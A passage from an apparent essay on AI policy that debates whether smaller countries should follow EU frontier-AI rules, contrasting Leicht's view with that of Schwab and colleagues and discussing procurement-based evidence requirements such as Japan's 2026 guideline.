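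Leicht also thinks the attempt makes safety look like a foreign project to Americans and uses up political influence that a country could use to protect itself. He would rather see governments defend themselves against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and prepare for income to move from their workers to American AI companies that they can't tax. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that such countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

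Schwab and colleagues reply that these countries have largely made this change already. Most of their rules cover how governments buy AI, how public bodies and banks use it, and what online platforms carry. The researchers see this as a different design, not a failed attempt to copy the EU. But they don't think rules on deployment can fully replace rules on development. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, and the images can appear in any country where the model is used.

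Leicht is right that a country such as Peru or Switzerland has little chance of forcing an American company to change how it trains its models. His case against the EU is weaker. The Commission has not yet used its strongest powers, so nobody knows how the US government would respond or whether the EU would back down.

Whether other countries benefit from the EU's rules depends partly on what those rules require companies to do. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the detailed risk documents only for Europe. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost too much. Each view is plausible for different duties. A confidential report to the AI Office does not help a user in Korea or Kenya, but an assessment does if it leads the developer to fix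 the model before selling it anywhere.

Smaller countries could still ask for evidence when they buy AI. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires checks before a system is put into use and after a major model update. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht considers that such a condition does not depend on where a model was built, unlike one that favours domestic suppliers. Requiring evidence would affect only companies that want the contract, but if several large economies asked for the same test results, most frontier developers would have a commercial reason to produce them.
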